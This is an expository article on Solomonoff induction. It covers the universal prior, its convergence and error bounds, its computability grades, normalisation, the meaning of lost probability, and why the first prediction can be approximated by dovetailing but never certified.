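# Can Solomonoff induction be started? The uncomputable prior and its computable approximations

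## Prediction by weighing every program

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and combines their predictions according to those weights. The method learns any pattern that a computer could generate, but no computer can carry it out exactly.

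The idea goes back to the American researcher Ray Solomonoff. An obituary, *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, calls him the first inventor of algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) described four models of prediction. One of them derives the prior probability of a sequence from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. He wrote in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the approach rigorous in papers of 1970 and 1971. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, therefore speaks of a Solomonoff-Levin approach. The main theorem about how well the method predicts is Solomonoff's, from 1978.

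### Learning by averaging

The data arrive one bit at a time. Before each bit, the forecaster must state a probability that it will be a 1, even for the first bit, when there is no past data to go on. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue that classification, curve fitting and most other inductive problems can take this form if the data are coded as a string.

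A *measure* supplies all the probabilities such a forecaster needs by assigning to every finite string the probability that the data begin with that string. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of any string equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. For example, if a dry Monday has probability 0.6, and a dry Monday followed by a dry Tuesday has probability 0.4, then a dry Monday followed by a wet Tuesday must have probability 0.2. The forecaster predicts by dividing these probabilities, so after a dry Monday, the probability of a dry Tuesday is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds.

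A forecaster who does not know which measure governs the data can average several candidates. Suppose one hypothesis, with weight 0.9, is that the bits are tosses of a fair coin, and another, with weight 0.1, is that every bit is a 1. The weighted sum of the two measures is called a *mixture*, and it is itself a measure. It gives a run of n ones the probability 0.9 × 2⁻ⁿ + 0.1, so the probability that the first bit is a 1 is 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55. If the first bit is a 1, the probability that the next bit is also a 1 is the mixture's probability for 11 divided by its probability for 1, which is 0.325/0.55, or about 0.59. This probability rises quickly as more 1s arrive.

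| Ones seen so far | Share of the all-ones hypothesis | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

Each further 1 halves the coin's contribution to the sum and leaves the all-ones hypothesis's contribution unchanged, so the division gives a higher probability that the next bit is 1. The forecaster never has to decide to switch hypotheses. A single 0 would rule out the all-ones hypothesis, which gives zero probability to any string containing a 0, and the mixture would then predict exactly as a fair coin does.

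A positive weight, however small, suffices for learning because a mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it can't fall below any one of them. Here the mixture gives every string at least a tenth of the probability that the all-ones hypothesis gives it. This property is called *dominance*, which means that one assignment never falls below a fixed positive fraction of another on any string.

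Dominance limits the mixture's total error. The product of the probabilities it assigned to each successive 1, 0.55 × 0.59 × 0.65 and so on, is its probability for the whole run, which never drops below 0.1. Infinitely many factors below 1 can keep their product above 0.1 only if they approach 1. The probabilities assigned to 0 add up to about 1.89 over the infinite run. Rathmanner and Hutter give the general bound for a deterministic source as ln(1/w), where w is the weight of the true hypothesis. Here w is 0.1, so the bound is ln 10, or about 2.30.

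When the source is random, even a forecaster who knows the true measure can't foresee every bit, so the right target is the true probability of the next bit. Hutter gives a short proof in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that a mixture's predictions converge to this probability. Call the true measure μ and the mixture ξ. Since ξ(x) is at least w × μ(x) for any string x, the logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) can't exceed ln(1/w), however long the string. This logarithm is also a sum with one term for each prediction. For bits, the expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared gap between the probabilities that μ and ξ assign to a 1. The expected total of the squared gaps is therefore at most ½ ln(1/w), even over infinitely many predictions. Because this total is finite, the gap converges to zero with probability 1.

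### From two hypotheses to all programs

That proof does not limit the number of hypotheses. The list can be infinite, provided that every entry has a positive weight and the weights sum to no more than 1. Each computable measure (roughly, one whose values a program can calculate) has a program, and programs are finite strings, so one can in principle number all the computable measures and give each a weight. Sterkenburg notes that one of Solomonoff's 1964 models was exactly this mixture over the computable measures, and that Solomonoff already knew the mixture itself was not computable. The construction that became standard instead uses a machine fed with random bits.

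The machine is a *monotone machine*, a kind of Turing machine, which is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It reads its input bits from left to right, writes its output bits in order without ever erasing one, and may go on writing forever. A universal monotone machine can imitate every other monotone machine. Its input begins with a description of the machine to imitate, in a code that marks its own end, and the rest is input for the imitated machine. There are many universal machines, and the theory requires fixing one as the *reference machine*, which is in effect a choice of programming language.

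Now let coin tosses supply the input. The *Solomonoff prior*, M(x), is the probability that the output of the reference machine begins with the string x. A given program p of length ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), one factor of a half for each toss. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, accordingly writes the prior as a sum:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

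A program is minimal for x if cutting bits off its end would stop it from printing x. Counting only minimal programs prevents double counting, because a program with unused bits added to its end is still the same program.

The preference for short programs follows from treating all inputs alike. Suppose each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs is equally likely. If a four-bit program prints x, the 64 inputs that begin with it also print x. A five-bit program accounts for only 32, and each additional bit halves the share again. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the sum combines two old maxims. It keeps every explanation that fits the facts, as Epicurus advised, and gives the simplest ones the largest shares, in keeping with Occam's razor.

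Prediction works as it did with two hypotheses. After the string x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. For the first bit, the denominator is M of the empty string, which equals 1, so the probability that it is 1 is M(1).

A toy case shows how unequal the shares become. Let the data so far be 0101010101, and suppose that on some reference machine three programs print it:

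- An 8-bit program prints 01 over and over, for ever.
- A 16-bit program prints 01 five times and then only ones.
- A 6-bit instruction copies the rest of the input to the output. With the ten bits of the string itself after it, this makes 16 bits.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, and the lengths here are invented, but the arithmetic is typical. The repeating program contributes 1/256, and the other two contribute 1/65,536 each. In units of 1/65,536 the shares are 256, 1 and 1, so the repeating program, which predicts a 0, accounts for more than 99 per cent of the total. The second program predicts a 1, and the copying program gives 0 and 1 equal probability because its next output bit is the next coin toss. The probability of a 1 is therefore 1.5/258, or about 0.006. If the pattern holds for ten more bits, the copying program must also contain those ten bits, and its share falls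 to 1/262,144 of the repeating program's.

The second program has to contain the number five, the point at which the pattern breaks, so its length depends on which number that is. Rathmanner and Hutter consider a sequence of n ones. The probability M assigns to a 0 coming next is, up to a constant factor, 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. A round number has a short program, so M, oddly, assigns a break in the pattern more probability after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny.

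Hutter warns in the same 2003 paper that a predictor built on the shortest program alone can be much worse than M, even though that program determines the approximate size of M(x). His proof of convergence depends on the whole sum over programs.

M is not quite a measure. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so their share of M(x) goes to neither x0 nor x1. This *lost probability* makes M a *semimeasure*, which is like a measure except that the probabilities of x0 and x1 may sum to less than the probability of x. Similarly, if the next letter in a correspondence brings good news with probability 0.5 and bad news with probability 0.3, the missing 0.2 is the probability that no other letter comes. One can rescale M into a proper measure, but this has a drawback, which the next section covers.

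### What the prior guarantees

M dominates every computable measure because the reference machine can imitate any monotone machine. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* derives this almost directly from the definition. Suppose that a monotone machine T has a description of d bits. With probability 2⁻ᵈ, the first d coin tosses match that description, and the reference machine then does what T would do with random input. So M(x) is at least 2⁻ᵈ times the probability that T prints x. Every computable measure arises from some such machine T, so a bound of this form holds for all of them.

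It follows that if the data come from any computable measure μ, then with probability 1 the predictions of M converge to those of μ. This is the convergence theorem, and a predictor with this property is called a *universal predictor*. The forecaster need not know μ or even what kind of process it describes, which could be a biased coin, the digits of π, or a weather model with a random component.

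Solomonoff's theorem also limits the total error. Write K(μ) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. The weight of μ in the sum is then roughly 2^(−K(μ)), and ln(1/w) becomes K(μ) × ln 2. In the form that Hutter's 2003 paper gives, the squared gap between M's probability of a 0 and the true one, added up over all predictions, has an expected total of at most

½ ln 2 × K(μ), plus a constant.

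*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* includes the same factor of one half. Rathmanner and Hutter omit it from the bound because they add the squared gap for a 1 to the squared gap for a 0.

Suppose a source's shortest program is 1,000 bits long, about 125 characters of text. The bound is then 500 × 0.693, or about 347, ignoring a constant whose size the theorem does not fix. (Counting both symbols, it is about 693.) A prediction that misses the true probability by 0.1 adds the square of that error, 0.01, to the total that the bound limits. M can therefore be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 34,700 predictions, on average, out of an infinite number. For a sequence without randomness, if the forecaster always bets on the likelier bit, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the number of wrong bets at no more than 2 ln 2, or about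 1.4, times the length of any program that generates the sequence. A 1,000-bit program therefore allows at most 1,386 wrong bets over the whole sequence.

These bounds limit the total error, which can fall anywhere in the sequence. If a source prints zeros for a million bits and then switches to something intricate, M will predict well until the switch and then start making mistakes. The bound still holds because the program for such a source has to specify both the intricate part and when the switch happens, and K(μ) counts the length of both.

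The guarantee's value depends on whether real data come from computable sources. Rathmanner and Hutter think this a very weak assumption, because every physical system we know of seems to be computable. Sterkenburg calls it an inductive assumption like any other, and a hard one to assess. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that hamper statisticians. Part of the guarantee holds without the assumption. One can score each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Sterkenburg shows that, on any sequence, a mixture's total score is worse than that of any one of its members by at most ln(1/w), where w is that member's weight. So even if the source is uncomputable, M's total score is worse than any computable forecaster's by at most a constant that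 depends on the forecaster.

### Three grades of computability

M(x) is a definite number for every string x. We need three grades of computability to describe how close a program can get to that number, and an election count illustrates all three.

A quantity is *computable* if a program can approximate it to any requested precision, with a guaranteed error bound. Officials counting votes in an election have such a bound if they know how many ballots remain. A candidate's final total is at least her current count and at most that count plus the remaining ballots, and these limits move closer together as counting continues.

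Now suppose that more ballot boxes may turn up and nobody knows how many. The candidate's total can only rise, so each count gives a minimum for the final total, but nobody can tell from it how many votes are still to come. A quantity of this kind is *lower semicomputable*, meaning that a program can approach it from below, with no bound on the remaining error.

Her percentage of the vote is harder to pin down, because one box may raise it and the next may lower it. If the boxes do run out at some point, the percentage will have settled on the right value, but nobody will have been able to tell when it was close. That is what it means to be *limit computable*. A program produces a series of guesses that may move in either direction, and the guesses approach the right value in the end, with no sign of when they are close. (Hutter's names for the three grades, from the strictest down, are estimable,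 enumerable and approximable.)

M is lower semicomputable, the middle grade of computability. A program can run more and more inputs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) each time a new minimal program p prints x, and the running total never goes down. A theorem in Hutter's 2003 paper establishes that M is lower semicomputable but not computable, for reasons explained in a later section. The theorem also explains why a theory of prediction uses semimeasures, since M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure and is one itself. Levin had shown that a program can list all of these semimeasures (with repetitions), whereas no program can list exactly the computable measures. A prediction, however, is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), and its estimates can rise or fall as the estimates of both terms rise. Sterkenburg gives a proof that the predictions are only limit computable.

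Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, discusses two well-known problems with the theory. The prior is uncomputable, and it depends on the choice of reference machine. Uncomputability affects even the first prediction, before the forecaster has seen any bits. That prediction is M(1), a sum over infinitely many programs that no finite computation can complete, so the prior is well defined but its definition seems to give no way to begin.

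## What must be fixed before the first prediction

According to Neth, a Bayesian forecaster has to start with a prior over all the relevant hypotheses, and no scientist or AI system could actually use the Solomonoff prior, because it is not computable. If we add that this prior is a normalised mixture over all programs, we get an argument that Solomonoff induction has no first step:

1. To predict anything, a forecaster must already possess the prior.
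2. The prior is a normalised mixture over all programs, so possessing it means possessing a list of hypotheses, a weight for each of them, and the constant that makes the total equal 1.
3. No program can compute these ingredients.
4. Therefore no forecaster can begin.

A sum can be uncomputable even when a program can list all its terms and their weights. The uncomputability of M(x) therefore doesn't guarantee the third premise, and we have to check the terms and weights separately.

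### The list of hypotheses

No program can produce the obvious list, which would contain every computable measure and nothing else. The reason is easiest to see with functions on the whole numbers. A computable function is *total* if its program gives an answer for every input. Suppose some program lists exactly the total computable functions as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Sterkenburg defines a new function by g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. To compute g(7), we run the listing program until the seventh function appears, apply that function to 7, and add one. This works for every number, so g is itself a total computable function and must be somewhere in the list, say in place 40. But then g(40) equals both f₄₀(40) and f₄₀(40) + 1, which is impossible, so no such listing program exists.

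The argument carries over to measures with a small change. Suppose a program lists all the computable measures as μ₁, μ₂ and so on. We build an infinite sequence z bit by bit, choosing the nth bit so that μₙ gives the first n bits of z a probability of at most 0.7. A suitable bit always exists, because the two strings we could form have a combined probability of at most 1, so at least one has a probability of 0.5 or less. Computing both probabilities to within 0.1 is enough to find one that doesn't exceed 0.7. The measure that gives probability 1 to every initial stretch of z is then computable, because z is. But it differs from each μₙ in the probability it gives the first n bits of z, so it is missing from the list.

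A program can list all programs by writing out every finite string in order of length. But it can't then discard just the unwanted ones, because no algorithm can determine which programs compute probability measures, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. A program may return sensible values for a million strings and then run forever on the next.

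Levin's 1971 dissertation, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), enlarged the class of hypotheses until nothing had to be discarded. The same method works for functions. If the list may include partial functions, whose programs run for ever on some inputs, then f₄₀(40) may have no value. In that case f₄₀(40) + 1 has no value either, so there is no contradiction. A list of all programs is then also a list of all the functions in the class.

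For prediction, we enlarge the class of hypotheses to include every monotone machine. Let λ_T(x) be the probability that a machine T's output begins with x when its input is a sequence of coin tosses. A program can approximate λ_T(x) from below, as it can M(x), so each machine defines a lower semicomputable semimeasure.

Levin also proved the converse, that every lower semicomputable semimeasure comes from some machine. The proof treats the random input as a point between 0 and 1. Each string x gets a region of that interval whose length is the current estimate of its probability, and the regions for x0 and x1 lie side by side inside the region for x. When an estimate rises, the region grows. If the estimates for x0 and x1 add up to more than the estimate for x, the construction delays their regions' growth until there is room. The machine prints the longest string whose region contains the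 input. So a list of all monotone machines gives a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions.

Levin had to give up measures as well because, as Hutter observes, a lower semicomputable *measure* is automatically computable, so allowing approximation from below would not have enlarged the class by itself. Suppose the estimates for the strings 0 and 1 have risen to 0.55 and 0.40. If the true values must sum to 1, the probability of 0 can't be more than 0.60, so the estimates from below also give an upper bound. The class becomes larger only if the sum may fall short of 1, in which case 0.55 is only a minimum.

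Using a list that a program can produce therefore means losing some probability. The list includes, for example, a machine that prints a 0, searches for a counterexample to some unproved conjecture, and prints a 1 if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the machine never prints a second bit, so the probability it contributes to the string 0 goes to neither 00 nor 01.

Such machines have an effect at every string, as Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show. Take any program p that makes the reference machine print x, with or without further output. Put in front of it an instruction to run p until a certain number of bits have appeared and then stop, together with the shortest code for that number, which is the length of x. The new program prints x and nothing else. It is longer than p by K(ℓ(x)) bits, where ℓ(x) is the length of x, plus a fixed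 number of bits for the instruction. Since every program for x has a partner of this kind, the lost share of M(x) is at least

c × 2^(−K(ℓ(x))),

where the constant c depends only on the reference machine. If the instruction takes 20 bits and the number takes 10, the share is at least one part in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion.

In return, the class contains a member that dominates all the others. Levin said he introduced the class partly because the computable measures have no such member. Sterkenburg doubts that the exchange is worthwhile for a forecaster willing to drop every computability requirement. Such a forecaster could use the plain mixture over the computable measures, which loses no probability and rests on a more natural assumption about the data. But anyone who wants to start with a program needs a class whose members a program can list, as Levin's can be.

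### The weights

Hutter gives each semimeasure ν in the mixture the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is again the length of the shortest program for ν. No program can compute K. If one could, a program shorter than a million bits could use it to find and print the first number whose K is more than a million bits. But by definition, no program that short can print that number.

Dominance, however, holds for any positive weights that sum to no more than 1, not only these. For example, we can give the ith machine on the list the easily computed weight 1/(i(i+1)), so that the first four weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20. Each weight equals 1/i − 1/(i+1), so the first n add up to 1 − 1/(n+1), and all of them add up to exactly 1.

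Levin in effect used weights of this kind from the beginning. The universal process in his proof first reads the number of the process it will imitate, written in a code that doubles every bit and then adds 01, so the string 10 becomes 110001. Six coin tosses produce this code with probability 1/64. In general, process number i gets a weight of order 1/i².

Wood and colleagues prove that a mixture with such simple weights is a Solomonoff prior. They also prove the converse, that every Solomonoff prior is a mixture with computable weights. Grouping the reference machine's programs by the code of the machine they imitate turns M(x) into a weighted sum of the λ_T(x). A machine with a six-bit code has weight 1/64, for example, and the weights are computable because they depend only on the length of the code.

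In the other direction, they start with a mixture and construct a universal machine for it, by handing out codes whose probabilities match the weights. A machine may need more than one code. The weight 1/6, for example, is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/128 and so on, so a machine with this weight gets one code of 3 bits, one of 5, one of 7, and so on. The mixture with the weights 1/(i(i+1)) is therefore exactly the Solomonoff prior of some reference machine. (The general theorem makes an exception for the empty string. M gives it probability 1, while a mixture may give it less, because some semimeasures do.)

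Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, adds that one can fix the list in advance. For any list of the semimeasures that comes from a list of all monotone machines, every Solomonoff prior is a mixture over that list, with computable weights that sum to exactly 1. The proof first gives each entry a small computable weight, no larger than its original one. It then combines what remains of the original mixture into a single semimeasure, which is already on the list, and assigns that entry a suitable weight. Any leftover weight goes to the empty semimeasure, which gives every string the value zero and so doesn't change the mixture.

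Together these results make up what Sterkenburg calls a representation theorem. Each of the following procedures yields the same class of priors:

- feeding universal monotone machines with tosses of a fair coin
- feeding them with random bits from some other computable measure, such as a biased coin, provided that the measure gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability and gives every machine's code a positive one
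- mixing all the lower semicomputable semimeasures with computable weights.

The theorem also removes a reason to insist on the weights 2^(−K). Hutter argued in a 2005 book that these weights are optimal, essentially because they never fall below a fixed fraction of any other lower semicomputable weights. Sterkenburg replies that every prior in the class can be represented with weights of this kind, which makes the claimed optimality "meaningless".

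Different weights lead to different speeds of learning. The source with a 1,000-bit program in the previous section had an error bound of about 347, ignoring constants. In a list ordered by program length, it would be at roughly position 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Its weight would then be about 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound would double to about 693. The larger bound allows more errors after the forecaster starts. Choosing the weights amounts to choosing a reference machine, and neither choice prevents the forecaster from starting.

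### The normaliser

The constant in the second premise, which makes the total equal 1, doesn't affect predictions. If we multiply the whole prior by 5, for example, the probability that the next bit is 1 becomes 5M(x1)/5M(x), which is the same as before. At the start, the denominator is the prior's value for the empty string. For M this is 1 by definition. For a mixture of machines it is the sum of the weights, which we have just chosen to be 1, so we don't have to carry out an infinite summation to find it.

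Lost probability calls for a different sort of normalisation. Suppose that M(0) = 0.5 and M(1) = 0.2. The other 0.3 belongs to programs that never print anything. A forecaster who wants the probabilities of the two bits to sum to 1 can divide both by 0.7, which gives 5/7 and 2/7, or about 0.714 and 0.286. Solomonoff proposed doing this again at every step. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give the rule as follows. The normalised prior of the empty string is 1, and for any string x and next bit a,

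M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) × M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

No single constant could have the same effect, because different strings lose different shares. The table below extends the example to two bits, with invented values for M.

| String | M | M_norm | M_norm divided by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.714 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.286 | 1.43 |
| 00 | 0.30 | 0.536 | 1.79 |
| 01 | 0.10 | 0.179 | 1.79 |
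| 10 | 0.10 | 0.159 | 1.59 |
| 11 | 0.08 | 0.127 | 1.59 |

The normalised prior, M_norm, is never smaller than M, so it dominates everything M dominates, and Leike and Hutter conclude that it predicts just as well. But unlike M, it can't be approximated from below by estimates that only rise. Suppose the estimate of M(0) has settled at 0.5 while the estimate of M(1) rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The normalised probability of a 0 then falls from 0.833 to 0.714. Because its estimates can fall as well as rise, M_norm is only limit computable.

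Leike and Hutter also consider the *measure mixture*, which excludes every program that eventually stops printing. Its value for x is the limit, as n grows, of the sum of M(xy) over all strings y of length n. A program that prints only 50 bits contributes to M(x) if its output begins with x, but it drops out of the sum once xy is longer than 50 bits.

Suppose that inputs that keep the machine printing for ever contribute 0.25 of the 0.5 for the string 0 and 0.15 of the 0.2 for the string 1. These contributions are the values of the measure mixture, and they add up to 0.4. The single constant 1/0.4 normalises the mixture for strings of every length, and the first prediction becomes 0.625 for a 0 and 0.375 for a 1. Solomonoff's rule gave 0.714 and 0.286, because it counts a program in full until it stops. The measure mixture requires knowing in advance which programs will stop, and it is harder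 to compute than M.

The ratio M(x1)/M(x) exists without either of these repairs, so a forecaster can begin without them. This does not settle whether a rational forecaster should use the unrepaired ratio.

### What lost probability means

Neth thinks that from a Bayesian point of view the unnormalised prior is "arguably a non-starter", because it violates the axioms of probability. In one argument for this, a forecaster treats 0.5 and 0.2 as fair prices for two tickets, one paying 1 if the next bit is a 0 and the other paying 1 if it is a 1. An opponent buys both tickets from the forecaster for 0.7 and collects 1 whichever bit appears, so the forecaster is certain to lose 0.3.

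Neth's other argument concerns accuracy. Suppose we score the probabilities given to 0 and 1 by adding up the squares of their distances from what happens, so that lower scores are better. The pair 0.5 and 0.2 scores 0.29 if a 0 comes and 0.89 if a 1 comes. The pair 0.65 and 0.35, which sums to 1, does better in both cases, scoring 0.245 and 0.845. Some coherent forecast is therefore better whatever happens, but it need not be Solomonoff's. Solomonoff's pair, 0.714 and 0.286, scores about 0.163 after a 0 but 1.02 after a 1, which is worse than the incoherent pair. If we instead score by the logarithm of the probability given to the bit that occurred, Solomonoff's pair beats the incoherent one in both cases. So the case for normalising is stronger than the case for Solomonoff's way of doing it. Neth mentions the variety of normalisations as a possible source of arbitrariness, and Wyeth and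 Hutter know of no canonical one.

Both arguments assume that another bit will certainly come. If the sequence may end, the opponent who bought the tickets for 0.7 may collect nothing. The numbers 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 are then the ordinary probabilities of three outcomes, and they sum to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty string the value 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure over the set of finite and infinite sequences, in which the lost probability at x is the probability that the sequence ends at x.

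Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reading to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which uses a mixture like M to choose actions that will bring it reward. The end of the sequence means no more observations or actions, so they interpret the lost probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. They show that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with zero reward. If every other reward is negative, an agent that knows its environment will therefore choose certain death whenever it can, because zero is the best total available. This means that subtracting a constant from all the rewards can change what the agent does, which it normally would not. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death along its actual history tends to zero, whatever the true chance is.

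An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows how much the reading of the missing probability can matter. At every step an agent may take a safe action, which gives a reward of 1, or a risky one, which gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends everything. The first reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3. An agent that normalised the missing probability away would expect to receive 2 at every step, so it would value the risky policy at 2 and choose it.

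Still, Wyeth and Hutter are not aware of strong arguments that lost probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. They offer two other readings. In the first, the lost probability is merely a defect, caused by some predictors in the mixture failing to produce a further prediction. In the second, it represents complete ignorance, and the forecaster should work with every probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In our example, the probability of a 0 could then lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8, and that of a 1 from 0.2 to 0.5. Such a forecaster can avoid the sure loss by refusing to sell the tickets for less than 0.8 and 0.5.

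Sterkenburg objects to reading the loss as the end of the world. Bit prediction is supposed to be universal because we can encode anything in the sequence, so he asks why we shouldn't encode the end of the world there too. Wood and colleagues' lower bound on the loss strengthens this objection. Suppose we reserve a code for the end, such as a certain pattern followed by zeros forever. M still loses probability at every string, including strings in which the end has already come, and that second loss can't represent the same event. For Sterkenburg, the semimeasure is primarily a formal device for obtaining a class with a universal member. He also questions Solomonoff's remedy, asking why, if a limit computable prior is acceptable, we shouldn't just use a plain mixture over all the limit computable measures.

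The origin of the loss suggests that it is an artefact. The loss entered the theory because no program can weed out the machines that stop printing, a reason unrelated to the world the forecaster is trying to predict. The termination reading is coherent and protects the unnormalised forecaster from the betting argument, but a belief about when sequences end needs independent support.

### What remains of the objection

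The third premise is false for the weights, and also for the list if we use Levin's class. The constant in the second premise equals 1 or cancels out. The first premise is also too strong, because before the first bit a forecaster needs only the prior's values for the strings 0 and 1, and can leave the values for longer strings until later.

One can even fix the first prediction at exactly one half. Wood and colleagues take any dominant prior, set its values for 0 and 1 to one half each, and halve its values for all longer strings. The new prior is still lower semicomputable and still dominates every semimeasure in Levin's class, with constants at worst half as large. It is not a Solomonoff prior in the strict sense, because it loses no probability at the first step, but the convergence theorem still holds for it. The second prediction remains a problem, because after a first 0 the new prior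 gives a 1 a probability equal to the original prior's value for the string 01, which no program can compute in general. Fixing the first ten predictions this way would reduce the constants by a factor of up to 1,024, and the eleventh would have the same problem.

With the weights 1/(i(i+1)), the first 999 machines hold 99.9 per cent of the total weight, so ignoring the rest of the infinite list changes the prior's value for the string 1 by at most 0.001. But a single machine can prevent a forecaster from calculating that value. Suppose the first machine, which has weight 1/2, begins by searching for a counterexample to some unproved conjecture and prints a 1 if it finds one. This machine adds 0.5 to that value if a counterexample exists, and nothing otherwise. As long as the search continues, the forecaster can't tell which, even after handling the other 998 machines perfectly.

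## Why the first prediction can be begun but never certified

A forecaster who runs programs one at a time gets stuck on the first one that never prints anything. *Dovetailing* avoids this by running all the programs in turn, a few steps at a time. Leike and Hutter use it to show that a program can approach M from below, and *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses it to search for the shortest program with a given output.

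### Running every program in turn

For the first prediction, the procedure needs only the reference machine and two running totals, L(0) and L(1), which both start at zero.

1. Start one copy of the machine with no input.
2. In every round, run each copy for one step.
3. If a copy asks for an input bit, replace it with two copies, one that receives a 0 and one that receives a 1.
4. If a copy prints its first bit after reading k input bits, add 2^(−k) to L(0) or L(1), according to the bit it printed, and retire the copy.

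A copy reads a bit only when it needs one, so the input it has read when it prints is a minimal program, and 2^(−k) is that program's term in the sum for M. The number of copies at most doubles in each round, so every round ends. Any program that prints a bit does so after finitely many steps, so the procedure eventually finds it, and L(0) and L(1) rise towards M(0) and M(1). For a longer string x, the procedure counts a copy when it has printed all of x and discards it if it prints a bit that disagrees with x.

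The table below shows only the rounds of an invented run in which a copy printed its first bit. The last column, 1 − L(0) − L(1), is the probability assigned to copies still running.

| Round | Bit printed | Input bits read | L(0) | L(1) | L(1) / (L(0) + L(1)) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.9375 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.667 | 0.8125 |
| 15 | 0 | 2 | 0.3125 | 0.125 | 0.286 | 0.5625 |
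| 400 | 1 | 3 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.4375 |
| 70,000 | 0 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.400 | 0.375 |
| 5,000,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.455 | 0.3125 |

Neither total ever falls. The unnormalised first prediction is M(1) itself, so each new value of L(1) estimates it at least as well as the previous one. The normalised prediction, which divides L(1) by the sum of the two totals, rises and falls. If the true values are M(0) = 0.45 and M(1) = 0.35, the normalised probability of a 1 is 0.4375. The estimate at round 400 is then off by less than 0.01, and both later estimates are worse. From the second prediction on, the unnormalised estimates also rise and fall, because each is a ratio of two rising totals.

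### Why no error bound appears

L(0) is a lower bound on M(0). Since M(0) and M(1) add up to at most 1, 1 − L(1) is an upper bound. After the last round in the table, M(0) therefore lies between 0.375 and 0.6875, and M(1) between 0.3125 and 0.625. Each interval is as wide as the undecided probability, 0.3125.

As the run continues, this width falls towards 1 − M(0) − M(1), the probability that a copy never prints a first bit. With the true values above, that is 0.2, so even the limit of the infinite run would only place M(0) between 0.45 and 0.65. The forecaster doesn't know the 0.2 either, because a copy that has printed nothing after five million rounds may print in the next round or never.

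The forecaster lacks only the size of the loss. If someone told the forecaster that the loss is exactly 0.2, the maximum for M(0) would drop to 0.8 − L(1). After the last round in the table, M(0) would then lie between 0.375 and 0.4875, and this interval would keep shrinking towards a single point.

When the probabilities sum to 1, the interval closes without such help, as the previous section showed for one-bit strings. *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013) extends this to longer strings, taking them in order of length. To find the probabilities of all ten-bit strings to within 0.001, for example, a program can raise its lower bounds until they add up to more than 0.999. No bound exceeds the true probability, and the errors total less than 0.001, so each error is also less than 0.001. If the true probabilities sum to 1, the program always stops eventually. For the first bit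 in our invented run, it would never stop, because the two totals never add up to more than 0.8.

Besides waiting, a forecaster can prove that some copies are silent, such as one that returns to an earlier state, with the same memory contents, without having read or printed anything in between. Each such proof moves a share from undecided to lost and narrows the interval. But finding all the silent copies would require solving the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop, and no program can do that in general. Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, gives this as the reason nobody can implement these predictors on a computer.

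The interval can still sometimes show which bit is more likely. If L(0) ever passes one half, M(1) must be less than one half, so the forecaster knows for certain that 0 is more likely. In the invented run, M(0) is larger than M(1), but neither exceeds one half, so L(0) never passes one half and this test never confirms that 0 is more likely.

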